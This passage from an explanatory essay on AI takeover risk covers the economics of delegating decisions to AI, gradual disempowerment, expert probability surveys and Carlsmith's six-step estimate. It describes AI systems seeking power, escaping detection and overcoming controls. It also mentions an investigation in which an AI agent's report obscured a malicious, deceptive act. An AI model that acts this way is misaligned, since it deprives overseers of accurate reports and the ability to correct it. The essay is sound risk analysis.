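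The irreversibility premise depends a lot on when people act. They can delay a dangerous ability before a developer publishes a model that has it. Afterwards, they can only limit how widely people use it and defend against misuse.

### Handing over decisions

People could also lose control without any attack, by choosing to let AI decide. They would often have good reason to, because AI decides better or more cheaply. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day for a company, and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 83 hours a day, which costs about $3,300 at $40 an hour. Suppose also that each mistake costs $100 and reviewers catch half of the mistakes.

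- If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, reviewers prevent 50 mistakes a day and save $5,000, so it pays to employ them.
- If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, reviewers prevent 5 mistakes and save $500, so the company loses money by keeping them.

As an AI makes fewer mistakes, checking its work becomes harder to justify. This reasoning leaves out rare mistakes that cost millions, but a company that has never had one may overlook them too. Reviewers can also make results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found when people worked with an AI that outperformed them.

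The investigation at OpenAI is an example of this pressure. METR's team had only six days to examine over a thousand very long records, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. It mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One AI agent's analysis failed to make clear that an act it described was malicious and deceptive. METR found no evidence that the agent had done this on purpose, but investigators who need AI to read the records can't easily check its conclusions.

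In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how such dependence could spread through a society. AI systems would become very good at achieving what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not as good at achieving what people actually want, such as fewer crimes. Each system would look successful, while people gradually lost the ability to steer the systems as a whole.

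Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, citizens and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money through AI could use that money to influence the state, which would itself depend less on citizens' taxes.

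Humans could lose control this way even if no AI had a hidden goal and every system did exactly what its owner asked. The owners would be competing with one another, so anyone who insisted on slower human decisions would lose customers, votes or wars to someone who didn't. Training AI systems to be obedient would not prevent this, and might speed it up, because people delegate more readily to a system they trust.

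According to Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), some Anthropic employees think that humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will.

Critics can point out that people can delegate decisions without losing control. Passengers let pilots fly them, but they choose the destination and can travel with another airline next time. People can judge many AI decisions by their results, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. This is a good answer where results are quick and visible, but it is weaker for decisions such as whom to lend to or what to teach, where the damage may take years to appear and nobody can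 see how the alternative would have turned out.

Current data show that people use AI heavily but don't establish how much control they have given up. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent had a shrinking one. So people still do much of the testing, but a growing backlog also gives them a reason to automate it next.

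These figures measure how often people use AI. To find out whether people could do without it, an organisation would have to turn AI off for a day or a week and see which work stopped, much as hospitals test their backup generators. Such tests would matter most for gradual loss of control, because there is no break-in for a security team to detect and most of the people involved would probably be pleased with the results while it was happening.

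## Expert surveys and probability estimates

Nobody can safely test whether people would lose control of an AI much stronger than today's, because a test that went badly could cause that loss of control. Researchers instead ask informed people how likely it is that people would lose control. The answers show how widely opinion varies and which steps of the argument are disputed. They can't establish whether a premise is true, because the respondents have mostly seen the same evidence as everyone else and may share the same mistakes.

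### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known figures come from a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of those contacted, had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team looked up demographic details of many people who had not replied, to check whether the sample was representative. That check can't show whether people who worry about AI were more likely to reply.

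Of these researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

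The question has no deadline and combines very different events. A respondent who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could answer 5 percent without accepting the independence premise. Another could give the same answer because they accept five of the six premises but strongly doubt the last.

A different random group, asked a narrower question about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The two medians can't both be right, because every catastrophe that fits the narrower question also fits the broader one. Perhaps the words "inability to control" reminded respondents of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. Whatever the reason, a difference between 5 and 10 percent in such a survey means little.

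Wording had a large effect elsewhere too. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116, though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Estimates of very small probabilities are even less stable. When researchers asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5 percent among those who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X".

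In a question directly relevant to the compute and data premises, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, but they also gave substantial weight to data, funding, algorithms and researchers' effort. Suspiciously many answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

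### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its members are chosen rather than drawn at random. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years.

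| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents therefore had to assume much of what the compute, data and transfer premises are meant to establish. Even so, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at only 10 percent, so most of the remaining doubt must be about what happens after AI becomes that capable. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws in time, which amounts to doubting the irreversibility premise.

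However, deaths are a poor measure of lost control. A patient AI that taxed humanity forever, as in Thompson's model, would not count as a catastrophe here, while a human dictator who killed a billion people with obedient AI weapons might. The panel also considered outcomes in which humans keep power. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The same experts gave the deadly catastrophe a lower probability and a later date.

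*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Among the five most severe risks, they gave "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" the highest chance of catastrophe, averaging 21.5 percent within five years if nobody adds new safeguards.

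This figure covers more than an AI takeover. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, but it could also be $100 billion in losses, which one very bad cyberattack might cause. The category also includes misuse by people, misaligned AI and accidents. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to the study, defines two narrower risks that fit the argument better. "AI pursuing its own goals" is close to the independence premise, and "loss of human agency and autonomy" is close to the gradual handover of decisions. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including these two, more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. They were judging the size of the harm, however, not whether people could regain control afterwards.

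Survey results can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend an event about extinction are more likely to be worried about it already.

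Kauk gave the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' had. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Loss of control appeared as the most likely cause in 88 percent of the answers. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing, so treating the models as 241 more experts would count the same human opinions again.

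### How well experts have forecast AI

Past forecasts help show how much weight to give these numbers. In 2023, researchers expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to, by 2040. Claude and Alpöge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. Both groups had allowed for some chance of an early success but expected a longer wait.

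Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions by a group unusually worried about AI and found that their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That is some evidence that these worried forecasters understood the technology. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because predicting next year's test scores doesn't require a view on whether a capable AI would defy its owners or whether governments could stop it.

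Experts' record of forecasting AI progress in mathematics suggests that they may underestimate how soon AI becomes capable. This doesn't show that they underestimate the danger by as much, because they have no forecasting record on the argument's later premises.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. It isn't obvious whether the specialists' greater knowledge of AI matters more here than the superforecasters' better records on other questions.

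*Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, looks for the source of such disagreements in what people say. It analyzes long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced the final one.

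The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. For each pair, the models looked for claims that could not both be true and for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. A September 2026 revision found 7,526 pairs that disagreed about existential risk.

| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
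| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is or was the case | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

The two sides therefore disagree much more about how AI will develop and what it will cause than about values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree largely about the irreversibility premise. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems could contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential failure.

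The argument that an intelligence gap would make AI uncontrollable appears six times, from four speakers, among roughly a hundred pessimistic arguments. The argument that misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity appears 14 times, from 12 speakers. The second argument includes a reason AI would act against people, that its goals leave no place for them, whereas the first goes straight from superior ability to danger. On the other side, the most common argument, made by ten speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Five speakers argue that AI lacks the drive to dominate because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution.

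These counts measure how popular the arguments were among one interviewer's guests, not how strong they are. The results also depend on the method. Differences over definitions made up 17 percent of root disagreements in the first version of the study but only 4 percent in the revision. The finding about causes and forecasts is more trustworthy because it held up in both versions.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts experts' views into groups that fit the six premises well. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" accept all six. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" agree that advanced AI would bring overwhelming power, but they reject the independence premise because they expect whoever builds it first to stay in control and dominate everyone else. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political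 order, so they mainly doubt the transfer or conversion premise. Two people can therefore both give a very low probability of AI takeover even if one expects a world dictatorship and the other expects the current order to survive.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Estimating the probability of each step separately and then multiplying the probabilities can make such differences visible. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have come true.

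| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Building AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that does so but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
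| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and in 2022 raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small adjustments to the individual steps are enough to produce that change. If both of the 40 percent steps become 60 percent, the product rises to 11.6 percent. Recent progress makes the 65 percent for the first step look low, but raising that step alone to 95 percent brings the product only to 7.5 percent.

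Any six-step argument is just as sensitive to the probabilities assigned to its steps. Raising each one from 80 to 95 percent increases the product from 26 to 74 percent. Few people can say reliably whether a claim about an AI that doesn't yet exist deserves 80 percent or 95.

### Why the product can be too low

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each stage, which multiplied to a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won, as sometimes happens at those odds, but Silver should have put the later stages above 50 percent, because a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

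The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 95 percent chance if it is hard and a 30 percent chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each step has a 62.5 percent chance, and multiplying six of those gives 6 percent. The correct answer is the average of 0.95<sup>6</sup> and 0.30<sup>6</sup>, which is 37 percent. Multiplying the steps gives this answer only if the chance of each later step rises once the earlier ones have come true, because their success is evidence that AI is hard to control. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, but it is hard to imagine that five surprising things have happened and then judge the sixth fairly.

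People also hesitate to assign probabilities as high as 99 percent, which can make their estimate for a multi-step argument too low. If each of six steps has a 99 percent chance of coming true given the ones before it, all six have a 94 percent chance of coming true. Someone who puts each step at 90 percent would get 53 percent.

The product also leaves out the other routes Dung mentioned. If gradual delegation separately had a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and the two risks were independent, the total would be nearly 10 percent rather than 5.

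### Why it can be too high

A list of steps can also leave out something the outcome requires. Carlsmith gives his fifth step a 40 percent probability. For that step to happen, the AI must escape detection, overcome rival AI systems and keep people from cutting off its chips and electricity. Anyone who overlooks the rival systems when estimating this probability will set it too high. If the listed steps multiply to 5.1 percent but omit two requirements, each 80 percent likely, the correct figure is 3.3 percent. This correction applies only to requirements that the original estimates overlooked, because counting a requirement twice would make the product too low.

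The choice of steps therefore matters as much as the probabilities assigned to them, and the total doesn't show either. If the two groups in the adversarial collaboration had each spread their doubts evenly over six premises, the concerned group would have given each premise about 76 percent and the sceptics about 33 percent. The same totals could also arise if the groups agreed on five premises and differed 170-fold on the sixth. A single line of research might then settle most of the dispute, whereas with evenly spread doubts they would have to argue about all six premises.
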